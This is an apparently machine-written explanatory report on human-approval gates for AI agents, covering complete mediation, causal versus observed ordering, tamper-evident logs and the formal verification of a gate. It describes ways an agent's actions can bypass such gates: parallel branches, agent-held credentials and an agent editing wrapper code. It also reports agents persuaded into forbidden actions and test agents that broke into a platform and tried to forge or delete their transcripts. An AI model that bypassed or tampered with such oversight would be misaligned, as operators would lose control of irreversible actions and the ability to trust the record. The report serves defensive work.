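# Approval gates for tool-using AI agents: when do they guarantee that effects come only after approval?

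## What is an approval gate, and what is it meant to guarantee?

An approval gate is a software component between an AI agent and its tools that holds back consequential actions, such as payments or deletions, until a human or a policy has approved them. The agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step, and its tools are functions that send e-mail, query databases, move money or deploy code. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 such tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of these tools act on outside systems instead of only reading from them.

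People install an approval gate because some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. They expect, for example, that no money will move until somebody has approved the transfer. Checking whether a given system meets that expectation is harder than stating it, because several pieces of software handle an action between the model's proposal and its result, and pausing one of them may not stop the others.

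### From tool call to effect

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, the agent looks up the order, e-mails the customer and issues a $120 refund. The agent can do the first two on its own, but a member of staff has to approve the refund.

The model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a $120 refund for a particular order. The host program around the model, not the model itself, executes the call and returns the result, which may shape the model's next step, as Surapani and colleagues describe. In many agents the host is a framework, a library such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK, that schedules the calls. If the model emits several calls in one turn, the framework may start them in parallel. Tool code then performs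 each call, usually by sending a request over the network to the sink, the service that makes the result durable. The sink is the payment provider for the refund and the mail server for the e-mail.

An effect is an externally visible change that a tool call makes. The refund and the e-mail are effects, but the order lookup is not, because it changes nothing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a test of the stop controls in six agent frameworks, treats an effect as happening at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer undo it on its own. An e-mail reaches that point when the tool hands it over for delivery, and a payment reaches it when the tool sends the request that captures the money. Everything earlier is preparation, including the model's proposal and any calculation of the amount.

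When a gate must act depends on the kind of effect. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules at the boundary between an agent's machine and the outside, separates changes to stored state from effects on other parties. Software can make a database change in a copy and later apply or discard it. A message to an outside party cannot be undone once sent, so the gate has to stop the shop's refund request before it goes out.

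The code around the refund tool, called the wrapper, submits the refund to the gate before contacting the payment provider. The gate puts the refund on hold, which means it records the request and withholds permission. A staff member reviews the case and, if satisfied, approves the refund. The gate then sends the wrapper a release, and the wrapper waits for this release before sending the provider the request that moves the money.

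Release usually follows approval, but either can happen without the other. In SoundGate, the gate that Khan built, an approval that arrives after somebody has cancelled the run (one execution of the agent on one task) results in a refusal, because a cancelled run gets no further releases. The gate releases the e-mail at once, without approval, because the shop has marked it as needing none.

The approval decision does not have to come from a person each time. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts a human judgment, an earlier judgment that the system has checked and found still applicable, or a rule that the governing policy authorises. It strictly distinguishes an approval from a record of one. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice saw or which version of the rules applied, and the action can run without anyone consulting it.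 In the paper's design, the component that performs the action must check the approval first.

A hold suspends the effect while the rest of the agent keeps running. In Khan's example, one branch reads a database while another waits for permission to send an e-mail. This saves time but occasionally causes problems. Suppose the support agent e-mails the customer that $120 is on its way while the refund is still on hold. If the member of staff then rejects the refund, the shop has made a false promise even though the gate worked correctly. To prevent this, the shop has to put the e-mail behind the gate as well.

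Some arrangements that people call human oversight do not hold actions for approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, distinguishes approval before execution from review after the agent has acted. It also lists triggers that halt an otherwise autonomous agent when a risk signal appears. A person reviewing afterwards can catch a mistaken refund and perhaps recover the money, but cannot prevent the refund from being sent.

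### Where the gate can sit

A rule in the model's instructions, such as "always ask before refunding", is not a gate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that treats agents as operating systems, explains that the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control can override it, because both reach the model in the same input. A customer's message is an example of such text. The check has to run outside the model, and Surapani and colleagues compare the places where it can, four of which matter most for approvals.

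| Place of the gate | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent framework | The call, its arguments and the course of the task | Tied to one framework, which must invoke it correctly |
| In a wrapper around the tool | The tool and its arguments | Blind to side effects hidden inside the tool |
| In a proxy between tools and services | Endpoint, method and credentials of each request | May lack any knowledge of the task |
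| At the service itself | The resource and the operation | Often identifies only the holder of the credential |

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gate of the first kind, in which the framework calls a hook before every tool call and waits for its result. SoundGate combines a wrapper with a separate process, so the decision is made outside the framework but the waiting happens in the tool's own code. *Kairos* works more like a proxy. It can hold an outgoing request at the edge of the host machine and let the agent continue with a stand-in reply, if the agent does not need the real one. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) guards cloud systems by having every interface that can change something accept only the broker's credentials.

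Surapani and colleagues see a trade-off in this series. As a gate moves from the model toward the resource, it can enforce its decisions more firmly but has less context for making them. A hook in the shop's framework can take into account that the customer complained about a damaged parcel, whereas the payment provider receives only a valid key, an order number and an amount.

How firmly a gate controls an action depends largely on which process holds the credentials for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that, before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the session token that authorised the merge. An agent's process may hold that token while someone else reviews the change, so the merge can proceed without the reviewer. Similarly, if the agent's process can read the payment provider's key, it can bypass the gate and issue the refund by calling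 the provider directly. *Guarded Commits* therefore gives the credential to one adapter, which acts only when there is a valid approval record.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The worry that a program might bypass its security checks is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* traces the concept to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small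 enough to analyse and test completely.

One of Anderson's examples shows how a sound check can fail because it doesn't always run. On a Honeywell machine of the time, a hardware check confined each user program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called on the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that check suspended. An agent has the same flaw if its refund tool goes through a gate but it also has a general-purpose command line that can reach the payment provider unchecked.

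In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the matching design principle, still called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For an approval gate, complete mediation means that every path to a protected effect passes through the gate. Wrappers, network rules and confined credentials are all ways to achieve this. A gate guarantees nothing about the paths it does not cover.

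An approval gate adds a possible wait to the 1972 concept. A reference monitor looks up an answer that already exists, but the shop's gate may have to wait minutes or hours for a person to give one, and the agent can keep working in the meantime. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that brings in human judgment before access, but their principles concern whether a program may act, not what the rest of the program does while a person decides.

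### The guarantee in four clauses

Khan states what operators expect of a stop as a contract with four clauses. Applied to the support agent, they come to this:

- **B1, approval.** No gated effect of the run happens between the pause and the decision. While the member of staff is reading the case, the $120 stays put.
- **B2, rejection.** A rejected effect never happens. If the answer is no, the refund does not go out later because some part of the agent tried again.
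- **B3, resume.** Each logical effect happens at most once. When the run continues after the approval, the customer does not get a second copy of the e-mail or a second $120.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout.** Once the caller has observed that the run has stopped, no further effect of the run lands.

All four refer to the commit point, so they can be tested by checking whether the refund request went out during the pause in a recorded run. The agent doesn't violate them by proposing the refund during the pause, computing the amount or submitting it to the gate, since submission is how a hold begins. A cancelled tool may also keep computing for a while, as long as nothing it does reaches the outside.

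B1 covers only gated effects, so the ungated e-mail may go out during the pause, whereas B4 covers every effect of the run, so a cancellation should also stop the e-mail if it has not yet left. B4 applies from the moment the caller observes the stop, so an effect may still land in the short interval after the click on "cancel". B1 applies from the pause, so a literal reading would permit a refund that went out just before the pause began. Khan's own gate has a stronger property that rules this out: it never releases an effect that needs approval until it has recorded a decision.

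Nobody has formally promised all of this. Khan calls the contract implied and derives it from the names of the controls, practitioners' guides, and documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing the execution of the whole workflow graph. The contract still allows parallel branches to run without waiting for each other, which is the reason for having them. Someone who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" is restricting when the refund may happen, not how the framework schedules its branches. This expectation is narrow and reasonable, but none of the six frameworks tested met the whole contract.

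None of the four clauses requires that a decision ever be made. They are all safety properties, which rule out bad events. Khan deliberately leaves out liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, so a gate that held every refund forever would still satisfy B1 to B4. The contract also doesn't require the member of staff to decide well, so a careless approval releases the $120 just as a careful one does.

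### Which actions deserve approval

Much of the writing on approval gates is about which effects should need approval, which is a separate question from whether an effect waits for its approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers that fit the support agent: searches run automatically, sending e-mail notifies the user, and sending money blocks until the user explicitly approves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules then deny the dangerous actions and allow the harmless ones, and a human reviews the rest. The aim is to avoid approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

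A mistake on either question can let a refund be paid without approval. Even a perfect gate would release every refund immediately if the shop's policy didn't mark refunds as needing approval. If the policy is right but the gate fails to hold a refund, the member of staff could reject the request after the customer has already been paid.

Evidence that fixed rules block forbidden actions is therefore not evidence that a gate holds an action until a person approves it. Uchibeke, who works for a company that sells such controls, publishes a sample policy that refuses a refund above a set limit, in an unsupported currency or for an unlisted reason. In live tests of the wider system, attackers talked the model into a forbidden action 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never in 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that fixed rules withstand persuasion better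 than a model does. The tests do not show whether a refund stays on hold while a person decides, because the reference implementation does not yet include the specification's option to refer a call to a human. The analysis also assumes that the framework correctly invokes the hook before the tool runs, so it does not establish that the verdict comes before the action.

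## What is the difference between enforcing an order and observing one?

The promise that no refund goes out before its approval can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that the approval has an earlier timestamp than the refund, which an auditor can check afterwards in a log. The stronger meaning is that the refund could not have gone out without the approval, in that run or any other. People install gates to get the stronger guarantee, but their evidence is usually a log, which can directly confirm only the weaker one.

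### Happens-before

Either reading needs a definition of "before" that works across several machines. The $120 refund involves the tool's process, the gate, the browser in which a member of staff reads the case, and the payment provider's servers, each with its own clock. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), pointed out that among separate processes exchanging messages it is sometimes impossible to say which of two events came first. The paper defines an order that uses no clocks at all. An event *a* happens before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, under three rules:

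1. *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes earlier in it.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. Some event *c* lies between them, so that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the two events are concurrent, regardless of their clock times. An approved refund passes through the following chain.

| Event | Where | What places it after the event above |
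|---|---|---|
| The wrapper submits the refund | Tool process | |
| The gate receives it and puts it on hold | Gate | A message (rule 2) |
| The member of staff approves it | Browser | The browser first had to receive the case from the gate (rules 1 and 2) |
| The gate receives the decision and sends the release | Gate | A message, then the order within the gate (rules 2 and 1) |
| The wrapper receives the release | Tool process | A message (rule 2) |
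| The wrapper sends the refund request | Tool process | The order within the tool process (rule 1) |

Rule 3 joins these links, so the approval happens before the refund. No timestamp enters the argument.

Lamport interprets *a* → *b* to mean that *a* can causally affect *b*. An event can come first by the clock without being able to affect a later one. Suppose the member of staff clicks "approve" at exactly noon, the approval takes 30 milliseconds to reach the tool's machine, and a parallel branch of the agent sends the refund 10 milliseconds after noon. Accurate clocks would show that the approval came first, but the refund left before the approval reached the tool. The two events are therefore concurrent in Lamport's sense, and the refund would have gone out even if the answer had been no.

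An event can also come earlier in a log and still be unknown to whoever has to act. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an agent that merges code once the tests have passed. The agent has received the pass, but a later check has found a failure, and the message about it is still in transit when the agent decides. A log sorted by sending time shows the failure before the decision, so a monitor reading that log would block the merge. The agent merges because it has received only the pass. For the shop, the message in transit might be a supervisor's withdrawal of an approval.

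Messages outside the system cause a related problem. In Lamport's example, somebody issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request on another computer. The system may order the second request first because it has no record of the call. The same thing can happen when a supervisor approves a refund by phone and a colleague issues it from another console. The approval influenced the refund, but no analysis of the system's own events can establish that. One of Lamport's remedies is to enter the missing information into the system explicitly. A gate makes this necessary, because a spoken approval releases nothing until somebody enters it.

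### One run and every run

Lamport's happens-before relation describes the order of events in one run, but an order is enforced only if it holds in every possible run. Suppose a developer doesn't want customers to get stuck, so the wrapper waits 30 seconds for the gate's release and then sends the refund anyway. Whenever staff approve the refund within 30 seconds, every event in the table occurs in the right sequence, with messages between the processes, so Lamport's relation holds. But if someone takes a minute to read the case, the wrapper sends the refund without approval.

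In the good runs the release could have influenced the refund, but the refund did not depend on it. A gate is supposed to create that dependence:

- **Observed order:** in this run, the release came before the effect.
- **Enforced order:** in every run the system permits, if the gated effect occurs, then its release occurs and happens before it.

This report calls an enforced order causal ordering and an order read off a record observational ordering. "Causal" is stronger here than in Lamport's gloss, where it means only that one event could have influenced another. *Cordon* (2026), a design that treats an agent's tool use as transactions, comes closer to the stronger sense. It says that one event depends on another when information or state from the earlier one influences the later one's argument, decision or destination, among other things, and it collects everything a side effect depends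 on into a set. But the set covers only one run, so finding a release in it doesn't show what the wrapper would have done without one.

A long series of good runs does not show enforcement either. Suppose the shop examines 10,000 logged refunds and finds no violation. If each refund independently had a probability *p* of going out unapproved, the probability of a clean log of *n* refunds would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that gives a clean log at least a 5% chance is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 refunds, it gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, so a shop with 100,000 refunds a year could be paying about 30 of them without approval despite the clean log.

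The wrapper with the 30-second limit could easily produce such a log. If staff exceed the limit in one case out of 5,000, we would expect two unapproved refunds in 10,000, but there is about a 14% chance of seeing none. Khan also applies the rule of three to SoundGate, whose code agreed with its formal model in 12 million randomised operations. That puts the rate of disagreement below about 2.5 per ten million operations, but does not show that it is zero, so Khan calls the result testing rather than proof.

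The bound also holds only for runs like those in the log. If the model happens to propose one action at a time, the log will show no unapproved refunds, even if the framework would let a parallel refund through without approval. The old count no longer applies once the shop changes the model or gives the agent a task with two independent steps. One unapproved refund is enough to refute the claim that the system enforces the order, but establishing the claim requires examining the mechanism that makes the effect wait, however many approved refunds the log contains.

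### What timestamps can settle

Even for a single run, logs may not show whether the approval came before the effect. Suppose the gate's log records an approval at 60 milliseconds past noon, the provider's log records the refund at 100 milliseconds, and each clock is accurate to within 50 milliseconds. The approval then happened between 10 and 110 milliseconds past noon, and the refund between 50 and 150. Because these intervals overlap, the approval could have come at 70 and the refund at 90, or the refund at 55 and the approval at 105. With an error of up to 50 milliseconds on each clock, the timestamps would have to be more than 100 milliseconds apart to establish the order, and they are only 40 apart.

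Errors of this size can occur without any unusual fault. Lamport puts the rate error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million, or about 86 milliseconds a day. Two unsynchronised clocks could therefore drift apart by about 170 milliseconds in a day.

Sharma and Shah (2026) propose an architecture for agent systems in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. They treat a timestamp as an interval, and when two intervals overlap, the order has to come from logical clocks, message dependencies or an explicit causal link in the record. (A logical clock is a counter that each process advances with its events and with the messages it receives.) They add that clock error can also make a policy decision appear later in the log than the action that depended on it, so a sound gate can look broken. A reader who knows that the refund cannot leave without its release can interpret the overlapping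 timestamps correctly, but that knowledge has to come from something other than the timestamps.

Better clocks would not remove the problem entirely. Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026), in *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, asked whether any monitor can report exactly when one operation finished before another began. Their setting is a set of processes that share memory, with no time limits on any step. A monitor there cannot record the start or the finish of an operation itself. It can only write an entry shortly before or shortly after, and where it writes determines what it can promise:

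- **Entries outside the operation** (before its start and after its finish) make the monitor sound. Every order it reports is real, but it misses some real ones.
- **Entries inside the operation** (after its start and before its finish) make it complete. It reports every real order, together with some false ones.

No monitor can be both sound and complete, even if its log orders all its entries perfectly. The proof relies on the small time gap between an event and its log entry. Processes can run at speeds that make the gap for operation A's finish overlap with the gap for operation B's start. Within that overlap, the two events can occur in either order without changing the log. The log is therefore the same whether or not A finished before B started, so either verdict would be wrong in one of the two cases.

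The theorem is about shared memory, not agents, but approval logs have the same gap, because sending a refund and writing "refund sent" are separate steps. By analogy, an auditor who wants no false assurance should have approvals logged after they are final and refunds logged just before they are sent, although some properly approved refunds will then look doubtful. An investigator who wants to be certain of a violation would prefer approvals logged just before they are final and refunds logged after they are sent. Then, if the approval does not come before the refund in a complete log, it did not come first in fact.

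The impossibility result does not apply to a gate, because a gate enforces the order instead of inferring it. The proof assumes two processes with no synchronisation between them, so that a scheduler can delay either one arbitrarily. A wrapper that waits for the gate's release before issuing the refund synchronises them. The system then cannot produce a run in which the refund comes before the approval, so nobody has to detect one.

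### Recording the causes, and sealing the record

Many recent designs for agent logs record which events led to which, so readers don't have to infer this from timestamps. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes organising audit records into decision paths that connect prompts, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations to the resulting action. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) gives a formal version in which every event except the root has one parent, and timestamps must increase along each path from parent to child. A coarse clock can give parent and child the same timestamp, so an implementation needs some way to break ties. The one-parent rule suits the refund's chain in the table above, but it fits less well where two people have to approve independently, because the release then has two causes and the tree can record only one as its parent.

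Companies that share no clock can still establish causal links between their events. In *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs*, Kwantes and Kleijn (2026) rebuild the order of business transactions from message records alone. Each company's timestamps only have to order that company's own events. Matching each sent message with its receipt then links events across companies, much as in Lamport's rules. The shop and its payment provider could reconstruct a disputed refund this way if both kept the messages.

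The quality of a record of a causal link depends on the software that wrote it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging an action and logging enough detail to reconstruct it. Its example is a database call logged without the query or the data returned. An approval logged only as "Alice approved", without the amount or the order number, would have the same defect.

Someone may also alter the record afterwards. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore keeps agent actions, including approval decisions, in ordered, tamper-evident chains anchored in a blockchain. Brömme's *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar proposal in response to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. As Brömme recounts, investigators found attempts to forge, edit or delete transcripts, so evidence about agents should not depend only on records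 that the agents can access.

Anchoring works by computing a digest of a record, a short string that changes if the record changes, and publishing it in a ledger that others maintain. Anyone can later recompute the digest and compare. Brömme notes that a match shows only that the record existed in that form no later than the time of the anchor. That bound alone is nearly useless for establishing whether the approval came before the refund. Suppose the approval's digest enters the ledger at 12:00 and the refund's at 12:05. The refund itself may have gone out at 11:55. Showing that the approval came first requires an earliest possible time for the refund, but an anchor gives only a latest possible time. The order of ledger entries does not help either, since it can reflect network delays, batching or the fees submitters paid.

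Brömme's remedy is a controller that numbers the events and puts into each record the digest of the one before. Nobody can compute the digest of a record that doesn't exist yet, so the chain fixes the order of the records, but not the order of the events they describe. Software that sends the refund, then writes an approval entry, then writes a refund entry will produce a valid chain. Brömme acknowledges the more general problem that a compromised logging system could suppress what really happened and anchor a harmless substitute.

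### Answering before the action

Traditional monitoring software compares a run with a specification and raises an alarm when the run violates it. If the violation is a refund, the alarm comes after the money has gone. Reviewers using CrewAI, one of the frameworks Khan tested, are in a similar position because its human-input feature collects their feedback only after the tool has run.

The same rule can serve as an audit or as a barrier, depending on when software evaluates it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a "Before" rule: if the agent calls one tool under certain conditions, it must already have called another tool with a suitable result. Software can check this rule against past logs to find violations. Because the rule refers only to earlier results, software can also check it when the agent proposes the call, and refuse the call if the rule isn't met.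 Bollig's conditions are also checked before the action. An agent that is about to merge checks its own causal past and takes a different branch if the test result is missing. Bollig proved that the locally computed answer agrees with the formal meaning of the condition, with the definitions and proof checked in Lean. The agent still doesn't know about messages in transit, so a merge can go through after a failure that the agent hasn't heard of.

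*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a tool that both observes and enforces order. It adapts Lamport's relation to agents. Events of one agent, user or tool follow their local order. A message precedes whatever its recipient does after receiving it. A tool call precedes its result, and the result precedes any later event that uses it. FORGE observes this order by recording the links in a graph as the agent runs. To enforce a policy, it suspends the call when the agent attempts a sensitive action, waits until its policy engine has received the action's whole causal history, and then returns a verdict. One sample rule refuses any unapproved call to a protected interface.

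A link in FORGE's graph means "may have influenced", and FORGE links a model's message to every message in the history that the model received. Palumbo and colleagues describe extra links as the safe kind of error, since they can only cause more blocking. That is right for a rule against leaking secrets, where each link is one more possible source of contamination, but under a rule that requires an approval, extra links can cause less blocking. If the support agent's history contains the approval of an earlier $20 refund, the graph also links that approval to the $120 refund, and a rule satisfied by any approval in the causal history would let the larger refund pass. The policy has to check that the approval was for that particular refund, as well as that it happened before the refund.

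FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never executes, provided that two conditions stated by Palumbo and colleagues hold. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before its external effect, and the facts it receives must describe the run faithfully. In their trials, an agent sent secret data to an attacker in five out of five attempts when only a prompt instruction prohibited it, and in none of five under each of three FORGE configurations. These results are consistent with the guarantee but add little support, because zero failures in five trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. The way FORGE intercepts calls is much better evidence for the guarantee.

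Monitors and gates also fail differently. If a monitor crashes, refunds continue without anyone seeing them. A gate crash stops refunds until somebody repairs the gate, provided the wrapper treats no response as a refusal.

### Why would an escaping effect wait for a gate?

An obvious objection to external gates is that they seem to work only if effects already wait for approval, which is what the gates are supposed to ensure. Khan's measurements found effects that went ahead while the framework had paused the run for approval. If the framework's pause did not stop those effects, there is no obvious reason a gate would.

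Khan replies that the pause and the gate act at different layers. The pause belongs to the scheduler, the part of the framework that decides which branch runs when. It suspends the branch that asked for approval, and the scheduler may still start the refund tool in another branch. The wrapper is part of the tool that the scheduler starts. In outline it does this:

```
verdict = submit_to_gate_and_wait(refund)
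if verdict is RELEASE:
    send_refund_request(refund)
else:
    report_refusal()
```

The scheduler can start this code too early, start it twice, or lose track of it after a cancellation. In each case the code still reaches the first line before the third, and the request goes to the payment provider only if the gate has returned a release. The framework still has the fault that Khan measured, but code that runs despite the pause now submits the payment to the gate, which holds it, instead of making the payment directly.

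As an answer to the charge of circularity this succeeds, because the effects never chose to ignore the pause. They simply contained no instruction to wait for it, and the wrapper adds one. But the reply depends on several assumptions about the code around the tool:

- **Every route to the refund has a wrapper.** This is complete mediation, which Khan presents as the condition of the whole guarantee, not as something the gate proves.
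- **The tool does nothing external before it submits.** If its code contacts the provider first and asks the gate afterwards, Khan counts that as a path outside the gate.
- **The wrapper proceeds only on a release.** The version with the 30-second limit breaks this rule, as does one that carries on when the gate is unreachable.
- **A release really stands for an approval.** The gate's own logic has to ensure that it releases no gated effect without a recorded decision, and the shop has to ensure that the decision came from its staff.

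The wrapper, like the provider's key, must be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit the tool's code can remove the first line. Khan's design addresses ordinary operator mistakes, and Khan does not claim that a wrapper alone can contain a malicious tool.

When these conditions hold, nobody needs to observe the order in each run, because it follows from the order of statements in a few lines of code and from the gate's behaviour. But forgetting a wrapper produces no error. The refund goes through without approval, and the gate's log shows no problem because the gate never received the request.

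### What logs remain good for

A gate log can therefore look clean even when the most likely failure has occurred, so finding that failure requires a separate record. The payment provider's statement lists every refund, whichever route it took. The shop can match each entry to the gate's releases by order number and amount. This comparison doesn't need precise clocks, and a single refund without a release proves that some path bypasses the gate. Similarly, Brömme says that monitoring can check whether the expected events were captured only if an independent source defines those events.

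Logs are also the only way to answer questions that a gate doesn't address. For example, after an employee has approved a fraudulent refund, investigators need to know what the request looked like and who approved it. The shop may also have legal reasons to keep such records. According to Brömme's summary of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and providers generally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident. A record sealed against later changes is useful for these purposes, even though it could not have stopped the payment.

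## What can be proved about a gate?

A reader can check the wrapper by reading a few lines of code. The gate is harder to check because it must correctly handle submissions, decisions and cancellations that arrive from many agents in any order. Khan therefore reduced SoundGate's decisions to a small algorithm and checked it with four verification tools.

### The admission algorithm

A submission to SoundGate contains the run the effect belongs to, a key that names the effect within that run, and a flag for whether the effect needs approval. For the $120 refund, these could be run 17, the key `refund:4821` (where 4821 is the order number), and a flag set to yes. The pair (run, key) is the effect's identity. A second attempt at the same refund has the same identity, so the gate can recognise it.

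The gate keeps four collections: identities it has released, identities somebody has rejected, effects on hold (`pending`), and cancelled runs. The key alone would not be enough to tell effects apart, because if two runs both used the key `send_receipt`, a rejection in one customer's run would also block the other customer's receipt, and the second hold would overwrite the first. Khan keeps both cases as regression tests.

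In outline, the gate's three main operations work like this:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is in cancelled:            refuse as cancelled
    if (run, key) is in released:      refuse as duplicate
    if (run, key) is in rejected:      refuse as rejected
    if needs_approval:                 add to pending, answer "held"
    otherwise:                         add to released, answer "release"
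```

decide(run, key, approved):
    if run is in cancelled:            refuse as cancelled
    if (run, key) is not in pending:   refuse
    remove (run, key) from pending
    if approved:                       add to released, answer "release"
    otherwise:                         add to rejected, refuse

cancel(run):
    add run to cancelled
    drop all of its effects from pending
```

A submission must first pass three checks that can refuse it. The order of these checks affects only the reason the wrapper receives for a refusal. All three must come before the approval flag, because the flag's last branch releases an effect immediately. If the check for cancelled runs came later, the shop's e-mail, which needs no approval, would still go out after somebody had cancelled the run.

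The staff member's decision reaches the gate as a `decide` operation, which can release only an effect that is on hold. Cancelling a run removes its holds, so an approval that arrives afterwards releases nothing.

The table follows the refund through both possible decisions.

| Event | If staff approve | If staff reject |
|---|---|---|
| The wrapper submits the refund | Held | Held |
| The decision arrives | Released | Refused |
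| The framework repeats the step and submits the refund again | Refused as a duplicate | Refused as rejected |
| A colleague later sends the opposite decision | Refused, and the refund stays released | Refused, and the refund stays rejected |

### Four properties and a condition

Khan states four properties of the gate, one for each clause of the contract B1 to B4:

- **P1, hold until decided.** The gate never releases an effect that needs approval before it has recorded a decision.
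- **P2, rejection is final.** The gate never releases a rejected effect, even if the agent submits it again.
- **P3, no duplicates.** Once the gate has released an identity, it refuses every later submission of it. The same key in another run is unaffected.
- **P4, fence on cancellation.** After somebody cancels a run, the gate drops the run's holds and refuses all its later submissions.

These properties describe the gate's verdicts, not what happens to the money. A conditional theorem connects the two. If every tool performs its external action only after receiving a release for that action's identity, then P1 to P4 hold in every run.

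Under this condition, the gate's guarantees about approval and rejection also hold for the payment itself. The condition does not prevent duplicate payments or payments after a cancellation. A wrapper that receives one release and sends the payment request twice meets the theorem's condition, but the customer gets $240. A wrapper might also receive its release just before a cancellation and send the request just after it. Khan acknowledges that a gate cannot call back an effect it has already released.

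### Does the theorem merely restate the design?

Khan anticipates the objection that all this amounts to "a gate enforcing P1–P4 enforces P1–P4". The objection is fair for the theorem's condition, which the proofs assume and the shop has to ensure by other means. It isn't fair for the gate, because it takes more than a glance to see that the algorithm has the four properties.

P1 looks obvious. Only two lines in the outline issue a release. The one in `submit` applies only to effects that need no approval, and the one in `decide` requires an approval, so it seems that no refund can get a release without an approval.

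But this argument fails because two submissions with the same identity can carry different flags. Suppose the refund is on hold, and a second wrapper with an outdated setting submits the same refund with the flag set to no. The refund has been neither released nor rejected, so it passes all three checks and reaches the last line of `submit`, which releases it without approval. The original hold is still in `pending`, so in an early version of SoundGate, a later approval would have released the refund a second time. The repaired gate keeps a held effect on hold whatever flag the new submission carries. The algorithm printed in Khan's paper, which the outline above follows for `submit`, does not include this repair.

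A second defect was that if somebody rejected an effect the gate had already released, the gate recorded the effect as both released and rejected. Because of the order of the checks, this would not have released another refund, but the member of staff would have seen a rejection on record for money that had already been sent. The gate no longer accepts any decision about an effect it has released.

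A randomised test found the double release, so Khan is only partly right to describe the two defects as faults that "testing had missed". Formal model checking found the contradictory record, and a second formal tool flagged it at the same point. Elsewhere Khan names a different pair of defects: a collision between runs that reuse a key, and an error in the order of steps when the gate clears out finished runs. There may therefore be more than two defects. A few lines of code with an apparently obvious property contained errors, so proving the property established something that reading the design had not.

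### What the verification tools checked

Three of the four tools checked a mathematical model of the gate, and one checked the running code. Khan describes this work as checks of one model at increasing scope and a limited check of the code, not as four independent verifications.

Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checked a model that follows the gate's Rust code line by line. It confirmed all 11 items, but only for operations that arrive one at a time.

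**TLC** searches all reachable states of a model written in TLA+, Lamport's specification language. It checked submissions, decisions, cancellations and closures in every possible order and found no violation. Closing a run marks it as finished, so that the gate can discard its records of the run's individual effects. The largest search covered four runs with three keys each and visited 74,805,201 distinct states in about 29 minutes.

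That number can be reproduced by hand. In an active run, each of the three effects is either not yet submitted, on hold, released or rejected, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations. A cancelled run has no holds, so it has 3³ = 27. A closed run retains only whether it was cancelled, which adds 2. Each run therefore has 93 possible states, and four runs have 93⁴ = 74,805,201. The same formula gives the 729 states for two runs with two keys and the 804,357 for three runs with three keys. The total grows so fast because runs share no state, and most of the 74.8 million states are new combinations of situations that the smaller searches had already covered.

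**TLAPS**, a proof system for the same language, removed the limit on the number of runs and keys. It checked that three facts are inductive, meaning that they hold at the start and that every operation preserves them:

1. No identity is both released and rejected.
2. An effect on hold has not yet had a decision.
3. A closed run retains no record of individual effects.

The four properties follow from these facts. TLAPS verified all 68 of the smaller obligations that make up the proof. This is the strongest result about the model because it covers a shop with any number of customers.

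Loom ran the gate's actual Rust code with two competing threads and tried every order in which their steps could interleave. When two decisions about the same held effect raced, exactly one returned a release. When a cancellation raced a late submission from the same run, the submission never got through. All three small test programs passed.

### The gap between the model and the code

A proof about a model carries over to the program only if the two behave alike. Khan tests whether they do but does not prove it. An attempt to prove properties of the Rust code directly failed because the checker could not handle the standard library's data structures. Besides the 12 million randomised operations, Khan compared model and code exhaustively for two runs with two keys. The test tried all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states, and the verdicts and resulting states agreed in all 14,580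 cases. Any remaining difference would have to involve more runs or keys, such as an error when a collection grows large.

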